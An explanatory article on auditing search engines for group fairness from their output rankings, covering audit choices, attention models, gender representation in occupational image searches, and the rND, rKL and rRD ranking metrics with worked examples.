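# Auditing search engines for group fairness from their output rankings

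## What an outside auditor can see, and the choices every audit makes

A search engine answers each query with a ranking, an ordered list of results. On many sites the results are people, such as job candidates, freelancers or potential dates. An audit for group fairness measures whether an engine treats groups, such as women or a racial minority, alike when it ranks people. In a black-box audit, the researcher sees what the engine returns but not its code, its data or its internal scores.

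In a typical case, a recruiter searches a hiring site for "software engineer" and gets a hundred profiles. An outsider runs the same search to find out whether the engine pushes women down the list. Search specialists traditionally asked only whether the list served the recruiter. In *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking*, Castillo (2018) argued that when the results are people, their interests count too, because a good position can affect someone's income, career or love life.

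### How the list comes about

Large search engines work in stages because scoring every profile carefully would take too long. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's general people search. A first model retrieves a broad set of candidates. A small language model then re-scores the best 250, predicting relevance (how well a profile answers the query) and engagement (whether the searcher will linger on the profile, connect, follow or send a message). Finally, the system applies business rules.

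An outside auditor sees only the final ranking. If a qualified woman is missing from it, the auditor can't tell from the list whether she never joined the site, the first model skipped her, the second scored her low, or a rule removed her. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of recruitment systems, is little help here because it found no figures in a 2017 account of LinkedIn's ranking for how many candidates pass each stage.

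The missing figures matter because a person's visibility may depend more on being retrieved at all than on where they rank. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, cite work by Jaenich and colleagues showing this effect. An engine could therefore drop half the qualified women during retrieval, spread the rest evenly down the page, and pass an audit of the order alone.

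### What counts as fair

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as gender or race, where discrimination based on that trait is illegal or a reasonable concern. Individual fairness requires a search engine to treat similar people similarly, while group fairness requires it to treat groups alike overall, by some stated measure.

A ranking can be fair to groups but unfair to individuals. Suppose ten candidates are equally good. Whoever is ranked first gets more attention than the other nine, so any single ranking of them is unfair to individuals. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) take this point from Biega and colleagues in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*. The same ranking can still be fair to groups if women and men proportionally share the places that get the most attention.

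Statistical parity is the form of group fairness in which a group's share of good positions equals its share of a baseline population. The baseline might be everyone who works in the occupation, or everyone on the full list of results. A "good position" is harder to define, because a ranking has no clear cutoff like the one between getting a loan and being refused. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) argue that parity matters more at higher ranks, because a place in the top five is at least as good as a place in the top ten, which is at least as good as a place in the top twenty.

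An audit's result can depend on how many of the top results it examines. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes eight college applicants, four men and four women, of whom the top four get interviews. Sorting by grades and test scores puts three men and one woman in the top four. Replacing the last of those men with the next woman gives M M F F, which satisfies parity for the four as a set. But interviews follow the ranking, so the first two still go to men. The order M F M F is as close to parity as possible at every depth.

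A different approach avoids cut-offs and gives each rank a weight for how much users look at it. Such a rule is an attention model, and exposure is the total weight that a result or a group receives. If rank $j$ has weight $w_j$, then the exposure of group $G$ is

$$E(G) = \sum_{j \,:\, \text{result } j \text{ belongs to } G} w_j$$

Castillo's version divides this by the number of people in the group, which makes groups of different sizes comparable.

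Low exposure deprives people of opportunities, which Castillo classes as allocative harm. He distinguishes this from representational harm, in which results demean or stereotype a group. His examples are sexualised results for the query "black women" and insulting autocomplete suggestions for queries about a group. Counting each group's positions in a ranking can detect lost opportunities but very little of the demeaning material, since a page could give women half the top places and still show all of them in sexualised pictures.

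### The steps of an audit

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) used LinkedIn's recruiter search tool to look up candidates in a range of occupations. They collected the rankings, inferred the gender and race of the people listed, and applied two measures of unequal exposure. Other audits take similar steps, though some omit the attention model or the statistical test.

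1. Choose the queries. Chen and colleagues, whose resume data Sapiezynski and colleagues reuse, tried 35 search terms in 20 US cities. Findings for those searches may not carry over to searches that nobody ran.
2. Collect the lists. On a dating service, Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated one search every 15 minutes for a week and got 672 lists of 100 profiles, with a good deal of reshuffling. One snapshot can mislead when results change like this, and sites can use legal or technical means to block collection.
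3. Label each result by group. Resume sites typically leave gender and race unstated, so the auditor guesses from a name or photograph, which produces an inferred label. Wrong guesses can create a gap or hide one.
4. Choose a baseline. US nursing has about 9.5 women for every man, so a fair list of nurses might reflect that; no such statistic exists for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with three years' experience, and there the auditor may have to use the full list of results. If the engine has already left women out of that list, the baseline inherits the omission.
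5. Choose an attention model. With the wrong weights, a list can appear to favour the group that it in fact disadvantages.
6. Compute a metric, meaning a formula that turns the list into a number. Two reasonable metrics can disagree about the same list.
7. Test the result against chance. One method treats each place as a random draw that yields a member of the protected group with a fixed probability, and asks how often such draws would produce so few of them. An auditor who repeats the test at every rank, or over hundreds of lists, will get false alarms without a correction.

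Unlike the other choices in an audit, the baseline and the attention model can't be settled with more data. For the baseline, someone has to decide what the right proportions are. An outsider usually can't determine a site's true attention curve, because the company owns the click records, and eye-tracking results from one site may not apply to another with a different layout or purpose.

### How attention falls down a list

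The general shape of the attention curve is well known, at least for web search. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, draw on an eye-tracking experiment in which 36 students looked for answers to ten questions, starting from Google. The students usually looked at the top two results and clicked the first far more than any other. Clicks drop more steeply than gaze. According to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), the second result gets almost as much visual attention as the first but less than a third of its clicks. An attention model built on clicks will therefore give lower ranks less weight than one built on eye movements. Sapiezynski and colleagues quote an estimate that the first Google result gets about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%.

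A search result's position attracts attention in its own right. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* recounts a 2007 experiment in which Pan and colleagues showed some students the normal Google results, some the results with the first two swapped, and some the results in reverse order. The students trusted Google's ordering more than their own judgement of the results. A group that an engine moves down will therefore lose some attention even if nothing else about its members changes.

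Much of this evidence is old, and search pages have changed. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people in November and December 2025 on simulated Google pages that put an AI-written summary above the usual ten links. Time spent looking at the links fell from 99.5 milliseconds per word at rank 1 to 70.0, 55.1 and 47.5 at ranks 2, 3 and 4. Below rank 4 it varied between about 36 and 54 with no clear trend, but clicks still followed rank closely. Participants spent four times as long on the part of the page visible without scrolling as on the rest, although it made up 44% of the page on average.

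People viewed the summary for 170.4 milliseconds per word, much longer than any link. The first link got 9% of viewing time, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages with only links. The studies used different set-ups and participants, so the size of the drop is approximate. Still, a model that gives rank 1 the same weight it had ten years ago probably overstates the attention the first link now gets.

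Items that stand out also draw attention, whatever their rank. *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021) found in another eye-tracking experiment that shoppers' attention gathered on an item that differed from its neighbours. Recruiters also read further down than web searchers do. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) asked 142 people recruited online to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of ten or twenty. The bottom half of the list received 18% of the picks for jobs where candidates differed widely in fitness and 31% for jobs where they were similar, compared with the 50% expected if rank had no influence. Merit explains some of the shortfall, because the lists placed fitter candidates higher within each group, so the 31% is the better guide to the effect of rank alone.

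The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about using exposure as a proxy for outcomes. Fabris and colleagues built one ranking that favoured European candidates and a mirror image that favoured non-Europeans, with equal and opposite effects on exposure. When participants relied heavily on rank, the pro-European order left non-Europeans 41% less likely than Europeans to be shortlisted, but the reverse order only made the two groups' chances roughly equal.

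### Collecting real lists, or planting profiles

An auditor can carry out all the steps above by passively collecting lists of real people. The auditor then sees what the site's users see, but can't tell why the engine ranks people as it does. If women rank lower, the engine may be using gender, or it may be using experience, job titles or something else that differs between the women and men on the site.

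To answer the causal question, the auditor runs a controlled experiment with planted profiles that match in every job-relevant respect and differ in one trait. Any difference in treatment must then come from that trait. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces this design to labour economics, where researchers send made-up applications to real employers. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent randomly generated resumes to 9,220 job openings under names that signalled race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a similar test of software, in which language models scored 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name.

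Chen and colleagues posted two resumes that differed only in gender on a resume search engine, and the two appeared next to each other in the results. This is decent evidence that the engine did not score gender directly, but it does not rule out group unfairness. Castillo notes that men and women complete some sections of their resumes at different rates. An engine that rewards complete resumes would treat the two test resumes alike but still give lower ranks to the group that leaves more sections blank, which an auditor could see only in the rankings of real people.

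Some audits test whether different viewers see different results. Datta and colleagues found in 2015 that women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs, which *Applied and Filtered* (2026) includes in the early evidence of bias in this area. Other methods need cooperation or inside access, such as the user surveys and code audits that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists among its six ways to inspect an algorithm. Code can show what the designers were aiming for, which output rankings cannot establish.

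### A ten-result example

One short list is enough to show how much depends on the auditor's choices. It has five men and five women:

M M F M M F M F F F

Yang and Stoyanovich print this list as an illustration. Their procedure for making such lists starts with separate queues of men and women and fills the places from the top. At each place, it takes the next woman with probability 0.3 and otherwise the next man, until one queue is empty. In this list, the men run out at rank 7, so the three remaining women fill the last places.

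| k | Result at rank k | Women in the top-k | Share of women in the top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | M | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | F | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | M | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | M | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | F | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | M | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | F | 3 | 0.38 |
| 9 | F | 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | F | 5 | 0.50 |

A recruiter who reads all ten profiles sees as many women as men, but one who stops after five sees only one woman. The share of women is higher in the top three than in the top five, so an auditor who reports only one cut-off can make the list look better or worse by choosing which cut-off to report.

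The choice of baseline matters just as much. The top-5 includes one woman, which is well short of the full list, where half are women, but exactly matches an occupation in which one worker in five is a woman. The two men at the top of the list are weak evidence of bias by themselves, because choosing each position by a fair coin toss would put two men there one time in four.

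## Image search: comparing the share of women in results with the workforce

In the simplest audits of search engines for group fairness, a researcher searches for pictures of an occupation and compares the share of women among the people shown with the share of women who do the job. A low rank matters less to the people in these pictures, some of whom are stock photo models, than it does to job candidates. The concern is mostly that people searching may get a wrong idea of who does the job.

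### The 2013 audit of 45 occupations

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) set the method that later audits followed in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They started with the occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the share of women. They left out jobs with no obvious search term and jobs whose names depend on gender, such as "tailor" and "seamstress". In late July 2013, they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of the remaining 96 occupations.

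Three paid online workers looked at each image and recorded whether it showed women, men, children or people of unclear gender. The researchers kept the majority label, then dropped occupations where the labels or pictures were unusable. They excluded "firefighter" because many of its pictures were dark silhouettes, "hairdresser" because most also showed a client, and "dishwasher" because the search mainly returned machines. The gender mix of the remaining 45 occupations did not differ detectably from that of all 535 in the BLS data.

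The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reports that for nearly half the occupations, the share of women in image results was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. That is a close match for 100 images, since a random sample of that size can miss a true share of 50% by almost ten points. Some other gaps were large. Women made up 11% of the people in the "CEO" results but 27% of US chief executives, and 25% of pictured authors but 56% of actual authors. They were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of those in the job.

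To estimate the typical gap, Kay and colleagues fitted a curve across all the occupations. If women hold a share $b_i$ of occupation $i$ and make up a share $s_i$ of its images, the model is

$$\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} = \alpha + \beta\,(b_i - 0.5)$$

The left side is the log-odds that a pictured person is a woman, so $\alpha$ gives those log-odds for a job where half the workers are women. The estimate was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. This means women would make up 43.5% of the people pictured for such a job, with a confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. The paper gives the figure as "about 45%".

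Kay and colleagues also tested whether image results exaggerate stereotypes, for example by showing more than 75% men for a job in which 75% of workers are men. A curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data slightly better than one that didn't, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). If this exaggeration and the overall underrepresentation of women are both real, they add up in jobs where men predominate and roughly cancel out where women do.

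### What a difference of shares leaves out

The metric in these comparisons is a difference of shares:

$$d = s_k - b$$

Here $s_k$ is women's share of the people in the top-k images and $b$ is the baseline. When $d$ is zero, the top-k, taken as a set, has statistical parity. For CEOs in 2013, $d$ was 11 − 27 = −16 percentage points.

The order of the images does not affect $d$. The list M M F M M F M F F F has five women in ten, so its score is zero against a baseline of one half. The reversed list, F F F M F M M F M M, also scores zero, although four of its first five images show women, compared with one in the original. In real results, Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that women appeared lower than men for many jobs. The Valley News reported that in this study the first man usually appeared in the second image and the first woman often in the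 fourth.

$d$ also does not depend on how prominently an image shows someone, so a small figure in the background counts as much as a face that fills the frame. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022) therefore measured how much of each picture the person's face filled, as well as how many women and men appeared, on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex. Of its 24 main comparisons, 13 were unfavorable to women, four were unfavorable to men, and seven showed no significant difference.

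How a picture presents someone can matter more than its size. Many of the women in the "construction worker" results were models posing in skimpy costumes and hard hats, and $d$ counts them like any other women. When Kay and colleagues had people rate the pictures, raters judged those of the majority gender for a job to be more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. These ratings may reflect the raters' own prejudices as well as the pictures.

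### Later counts

Pew repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2018, using software to identify gender in more than 10,000 images covering 105 occupations. Men were 60% of the people shown. In 57% of the occupations, men made up a larger share of the people in the images than of the workforce. In the best-known example, "CEO", women were 10% of the people in the top 100 images, little changed from five years earlier, but 28% of chief executives.

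Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared the gender and race of people in image results with the US workforce of 2020. They found that an occupation with 50% women would have 42% women in its images. That figure is within the margin of error of the 2013 estimate, and the researchers also concluded that there had been little improvement. People of colour made up 16% of the images for an occupation where they held 22% of the jobs.

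Which group was more underrepresented depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Women's share of the images was eight percentage points below their baseline, and the share for people of colour was six points below theirs. Relative to those baselines, the shortfall was 16% for women and 27% for people of colour. The same gap in points is a larger proportion of a smaller group's baseline, so an auditor who compares groups of different sizes should report the ratio as well.

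The largest count is in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched Google for 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "neighbour", in August 2020 and collected 349,500 images. Three people judged the gender of each face. The researchers scored each term from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and the 685 occupations they could match to BLS data averaged 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce. These scores mean that women made up 42.5% of the people in the images and 46% of the workforce, a gap of 3.5 points. Metaxa and colleagues found a larger gap, but theirs is for an evenly split job. The average here includes jobs done mostly by women, where Kay and colleagues found little or no shortfall.

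Guilbeault and colleagues also compared images with text. They used a language model trained on Google News articles to measure each term's association with words such as "he" or "she", and put the result on the same −1 to 1 scale. Over 2,986 terms, the average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. The sizes are hard to compare because one score is based on counts of faces and the other on associations between words, though other ways of rescaling the text score gave similar results. Part of the difference arises because a photograph of a doctor, for example, nearly always suggests a gender, while a sentence about one need not mention it.

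These figures are dated, since the latest describe Google in about 2020. Newer audits are narrower, and their results are mixed. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined image searches for candidates before the 2023 Swiss federal election. Women were 38.7% of the people shown in one round of searches and 39.1% in the next. Their share of the images was only weakly correlated (0.12) with their share of the official candidate lists, the most obvious baseline. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) found a higher share of women in search images than in the profession. Gaps are larger in AI-generated images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the share of women in images from four versions of Stable Diffusion was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below US workforce figures.

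### Rewording the query

The results for "CEO" improved at some point after Pew's count. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) found that a Google search for "CEO" returned a reasonable share of women. But when they added a country to the query, the first results were almost all men for "CEO United States" and all men for "CEO UK". Adding a country changed Bing's results in a similar way.

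They then tested ten occupations, with and without "United States" in the query, on Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia). They collected up to 200 images per search, more than 18,000 in all. Adding the country changed the share of women on all four engines, especially in the top 50 images. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave significantly different shares of women, though the difference shrank as they counted more images.

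Feng and Shah scored a whole list by measuring how far the gender mix of the top k results was from the workforce's at every cut-off k, then averaging these differences. A score of zero means the two match at every cut-off. With "United States" in the query, Google's results scored 0.189 for software developers, 0.172 for CEOs and 0.040 for engineers. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show which gender was underrepresented.

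Re-ordering the same CEO images to follow the workforce share as closely as possible lowered the score from 0.172 to 0.021. Since re-ordering adds no images, Google's results already included enough images of women to come close to the workforce share, but Google had ranked too many of them low.

In a University of Washington article on the work, Shah compares repairing one query at a time to "whack-a-mole". The results are consistent with Google having made such a repair, but they don't prove it. An outsider can't tell whether Google adjusted "CEO" specifically or newer photographs changed the results. The longer query may also return different kinds of pages, such as profiles of the heads of large US companies, among whom the share of women may differ from the share among all chief executives.

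In either case, a good result for one query is weak evidence about other queries. *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024) criticizes this research more broadly for relying on narrow sets of queries chosen by the researchers, and instead audits image searches that real users made. Auditors who have to choose the queries can at least try several wordings of each and report how much the results vary.

### Searching for a "person"

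Occupational audits need a figure for the share of women in each occupation. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, largely avoided this need by searching for "person". About half of all people are women, so an equal split between women and men in the results also reflects the population accurately.

They ran the search on Google in each country's main language, through connections that made them appear to be in that country, and counted women and men in the first 100 images. In November 2021, men were about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. Across 52 countries, the share of men tended to be higher where a World Economic Forum index showed more inequality between women and men in work, education, health and politics. The pattern was similar in an earlier round covering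 37 countries.

This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because countries differ in language, in how many photographs they put online and in what their users click on, as well as in equality. Individual countries' scores were also unstable. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the correlation between the August and November figures was 0.60, so Belgium's 30% may not be a reliable measure for that country. Variation by place and time also complicates audits of general web search.

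### Do the pictures change what people believe?

Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of eight images with an altered gender mix and asked again. On average, the second answer followed this equation, with all quantities as shares:

$$\text{new estimate} = 0.074 + 0.070 \times \text{share shown} + 0.803 \times \text{old estimate}$$

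The effect of the pictures was statistically significant but small. Going from a page with no women to one with only women would raise people's estimate of the share of women in an occupation by seven points. The gap for CEOs in 2013, when women were 11% of the image results but 27% of the workforce, would lower it by about one point. People's first estimates were also fairly accurate, with the BLS figures accounting for about 72% of the variation in them.

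Pictures influence people more when they know nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed invented results pages for four obscure occupations, such as "peruker" (a wig-maker), to 130 Americans. After a page with nine men for every woman, 31% of answers named a woman as the more likely worker, compared with 58% after an evenly split page. Participants were also more likely to choose a female applicant over a male one after seeing the even page. They made a single hiring choice right after looking at the pictures, with little else to go on, so the effect on a real employer is probably smaller.

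Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 people run searches. Some looked up occupations in Google Images, others looked them up in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. The Google Images group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. The Google News group's associations did not differ from the control group's.

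None of these experiments followed people through years of ordinary searching. Kay and colleagues suggest that small effects could build up, citing research on how television shapes viewers' picture of the world, but they did not test this. The evidence supports a small shift for familiar jobs and a larger one for unfamiliar jobs, at least in the short term.

### Which baseline is right?

The audit of image search results for ophthalmologists shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Women were 36% of the people in the images.

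| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Difference for search images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ophthalmologists | 27% | +9 points | Too many women |
| Canadian ophthalmologists | 29% | +7 points | Too many women |
| Equal split | 50% | −14 points | Too few women |

The world's workforce is another possible baseline, because people everywhere use the same few search engines. The images show too few women if more than 36% of the world's ophthalmologists are women, and too many if less than 36% are. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which analyzes AI-made images and sorts jobs by the share of women in Finland, acknowledges that national figures can mislead in other countries. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measured the effect of switching baselines for image generators. The generators exaggerated men's share more in stereotypically male professions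 than in stereotypically female ones, and the difference was 17.6 points against US figures but 11.4 against global ones.

An auditor could instead compare the results with all the pictures of ophthalmologists on the web. Unlike the workforce comparisons, this would separate the imbalance the engine adds from the imbalance already on the web. However, nobody outside the company has a full count of those pictures. This baseline also treats the web's existing imbalance as acceptable, which is hard to justify if the engine has plenty of pictures of both women and men to choose from. Guilbeault told Stanford's business school that there are more images of men online but ample images of both genders for every occupation in the study.

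Researchers disagree about what image results are for. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* that results should reflect real proportions without adding to existing inequality. Their main argument is that correcting for inequality requires a picture of the ideal world, but cultures disagree about that ideal and no data exist for it. This objection is strong against any elaborate ideal but weaker against an equal split, which is as easy to measure as a workforce share. People can still disagree about whether an equal split is the right goal.

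The case against mirroring is that accurate pictures of an unequal workforce may help keep it unequal. If girls rarely see women engineers, fewer may consider engineering, and accurate pictures will continue to show few women. Metaxa and colleagues found that the mix of people in image results affected whether viewers felt they would belong in an occupation, which supports the first step of this argument. A single viewing in an experiment can't establish the much bigger claim that image results change anyone's career.

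Showing equal numbers of women and men makes results less accurate for jobs that are not evenly split. Kay and colleagues' equation implies that, for a job with 10% women, an evenly split page would raise a viewer's estimate of women's share by about three points more than an accurate page would. Equal results would also often mean showing fewer women. According to BLS figures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), women were 87.3% of US registered nurses in 2025, so a page with 80% women would have too few by the workforce standard and far too many by the equal one.

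Leaving the choice to users would probably satisfy neither side. When Kay and colleagues asked people to choose a picture for a business presentation, they tended to pick someone of the majority gender for the job, even after controlling for how professional each picture looked. People also gave higher ratings to pages that matched the stereotype. A search engine that learns from clicks could therefore come to show more men in male-dominated jobs than either standard allows.

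The experiments on beliefs can't settle which baseline is right, because they measure how much images change people's beliefs, not what people ought to believe. An auditor can still reach a firm verdict when the share of women is above or below every plausible baseline. In 2013, women made up 11% of the results for "CEO", below both their 27% share of the job and an equal split of 50%. A page of results for "person" with 90% men also fell below every plausible baseline for women. For ophthalmologists, the verdict depends on the baseline, so the auditor has to name one and defend it.

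## The first metrics that count rank: rND, rKL and rRD

The difference of shares used in image audits gives the list M M F M M F M F F F a perfect score, although men take four of the first five places. In 2016 Yang and Stoyanovich proposed three metrics that take order into account, and published them at a database conference the following year. Each metric compares the top of a list, cut at several depths, with the whole list, and combines the comparisons into one score from 0 (parity at every depth checked) to 1 (the worst possible order).

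### The formulas

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the cut-offs. Yang and Stoyanovich use every tenth rank: 10, 20, 30 and so on to the end of the list.
2. At each cut-off k, measure the gap between the protected group's share of the top-k and its share of the full list.
3. Divide the gap by the logarithm of k, so that a gap near the top counts for more.
4. Add up the results and divide by Z, the largest total that any ordering of the same people could produce.

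Steps 3 and 4 come from a standard measure of search quality called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which also gives less weight to lower ranks and divides by the score of an extreme case. The weight falls slowly with rank: a gap in the top 10 counts only twice as much as the same gap in the top 100. In a list of 1,000 results, the top-10 comparison carries only about 2.5% of the total weight.

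The metrics differ in how they measure the gap. Let $K$ be the set of cut-offs, $s_k$ the protected group's share of the top-k, and $b$ its share of the full list. The normalised discounted difference, rND, takes the plain difference and ignores its sign:

$$\text{rND} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{|s_k - b|}{\log_2 k}$$

The normalised discounted KL-divergence, rKL, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one set of proportions is from another:

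$$\text{rKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{1}{\log_2 k}\left[s_k \log_2\frac{s_k}{b} + (1-s_k)\log_2\frac{1-s_k}{1-b}\right]$$

The two terms in the brackets are for the protected group and everyone else. With one term per group, the same formula covers several racial or age groups at once, which rND can't do.

The normalised discounted ratio, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other people in the top-k with the same ratio in the full list:

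$$\text{rRD} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{1}{\log_2 k}\left|\frac{s_k}{1-s_k} - \frac{b}{1-b}\right|$$

If either group is missing from the top-k, Yang and Stoyanovich set that ratio to 0, which avoids dividing by zero but causes problems later.

### The ten-result list, scored

The original cut-offs don't work for the ranking M M F M M F M F F F because a ten-result list includes only one of them, rank 10. At that rank, the top-k is the full list, so the gap is always zero. Z is also zero, so the score is zero divided by zero.

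With a cut-off every five ranks, rank 10 still adds nothing and the score depends entirely on rank 5. Women hold one of the first five places, so $s_5$ = 0.2, while $b$ = 0.5. If all the men came first, $s_5$ would be 0, and that order supplies Z. The logarithms cancel because only one cut-off has a gap:

$$\text{rND} = \frac{|0.2-0.5|}{|0-0.5|} = 0.60$$

$$\text{rKL} = \frac{0.2\log_2 0.4 + 0.8\log_2 1.6}{\log_2 2} = 0.28$$

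$$\text{rRD} = \frac{|1/4 - 5/5|}{|0/5 - 5/5|} = 0.75$$

The same list therefore looks mildly or severely unfair depending on the formula. The score also depends on the cut-offs. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues note in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) that some researchers check every tenth rank and others check every rank. Checking every rank of the ten-result list raises its rND from 0.60 to 0.76, using a discount of $\log_2(k+1)$ because $\log_2(k)$ is zero at rank 1. Wide gaps between cut-offs also hide changes in order between them. With a cut-off every five ranks, the only woman in the top five could move from rank 3 to rank 1 without changing any of the three scores.

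### Which group is behind?

The scores for other orders of the same ten people show a bigger problem. The scores in the rRD column again use the Z from the order with all the men first.

| Order | Women in the top five | rND | rKL | rRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M M M M M F F F F F | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M M F M M F M F F F | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| M F M F M F M F M F | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
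| F M F M F M F M F M | 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| F F F M F M M F M M | 4 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 3.00 |
| F F F F F M M M M M | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

rND and rKL give a list and its mirror image the same score. An rND of 0.60 could mean that the engine pushes women down or that it pushes men down. Schumacher and colleagues count this as a failure of "distinguishability of groups" and suggest dropping the absolute value from rND, which would give the ten-result list a score of −0.60. A signed score has its own weakness, since a shortage of women in the top ten could cancel out a surplus in the top fifty. It is simpler to print the shares at each cut-off next to the score. The problem also affects NDKL, a later variant of rKL that *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) applied to LinkedIn.

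rRD does distinguish the two directions, but not usefully. With four women in the top five it reaches 3.00, on a scale that should stop at 1. The strict definition of Z, the largest total that any order can produce, would repair the scale, because that order has four women and one man in its top five. The original list would then score 0.25 instead of 0.75. And with five women in the top five, the rule about missing groups sets the ratio to 0, so rRD scores an all-female top five exactly as it scores an all-male one.

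The breakdown is worse when the protected group is the majority. Suppose the group makes up 80% of a long list, a ratio of 4 to 1. A top ten with eight members of the group has no gap. Nine members give a ratio of 9 and a gap of 5, while no members give a ratio of 0 and a gap of 4. rRD therefore scores one extra member as more unfair than excluding the group entirely. Yang and Stoyanovich concluded that rRD works only when the protected group is at most half of the list and the ranking favours the other group. To check the second condition, an auditor must already know which group the ranking favours, which is much of what the metric was supposed to show.

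The choice of Z also distorts rND for small groups. In a ranking of twenty results with four women and a cut-off every five ranks, the women's share of the top five can fall at most 20 percentage points below their 20% baseline, but it can rise 60 points above it. The worst possible order by the strict definition therefore puts the women first, and the order that puts them last scores only 0.59. Schumacher and colleagues found the same tendency in longer lists, and warn that pushing a small minority to the bottom can produce a score that looks nearly fair.

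Some researchers calculate Z differently. *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022) takes it from a dummy list with the protected group at the end, which would give those twenty results a score of 1. Two papers can therefore report different values of rND for the same list, so readers need to know how each calculated Z before comparing them. This still matters because researchers continue to use these metrics. For example, *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) uses rKL, with Z as the largest attainable value.

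### Tests on artificial and real lists

To check that the metrics respond to unfairness, Yang and Stoyanovich generated lists whose unfairness they knew in advance. They used the generator that produced the ten-result list and varied f, the probability that the next person comes from the protected group. At f = 0 the whole protected group comes last, and at f = 1 it comes first.

They generated lists of 1,000 items with 200, 500 or 800 protected members and varied f. rND and rKL were lowest when f matched the group's share of the list (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) and rose on either side. rKL changed more smoothly with f, which helps engineers train a ranking system to reduce rKL but makes little difference to an auditor. These tests confirm that the formulas detect the kind of unfairness the generator creates, but they can't show whether a given score corresponds to real harm.

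The real data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had analysed nearly 7,000 records of US criminal defendants to look for bias in software that predicts reoffending. Yang and Stoyanovich sorted the defendants in three ways and measured parity by race (51% were black) and by gender (19% were women).

| Defendants sorted by | rND, race | rKL, race | rND, gender | rRD, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
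| Predicted reoffending | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Predicted violent reoffending | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Number of prior arrests | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

There is no rRD for race because black defendants were the majority. For gender, rKL was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three cases.

Yang and Stoyanovich remark that the ranking by prior arrests looks much more unfair by rND (0.23) than by rKL (0.04). Most of this difference comes from scale. For small gaps, the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Accordingly, when the list is sorted by prior arrests instead of predicted scores, rND falls by about half and rKL by about three quarters. By both metrics, race and rank are less closely linked in the list sorted by arrests.

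The gender columns contain a real disagreement, though a small one. rND puts violent reoffending slightly above prior arrests, and rRD reverses them.

The table doesn't show whether a group is concentrated at the top or the bottom of a ranking. An rND of 0.44 would be the same whether black defendants were concentrated at the high-risk end or the low-risk end, even though a high place on a list of likely reoffenders is a disadvantage.

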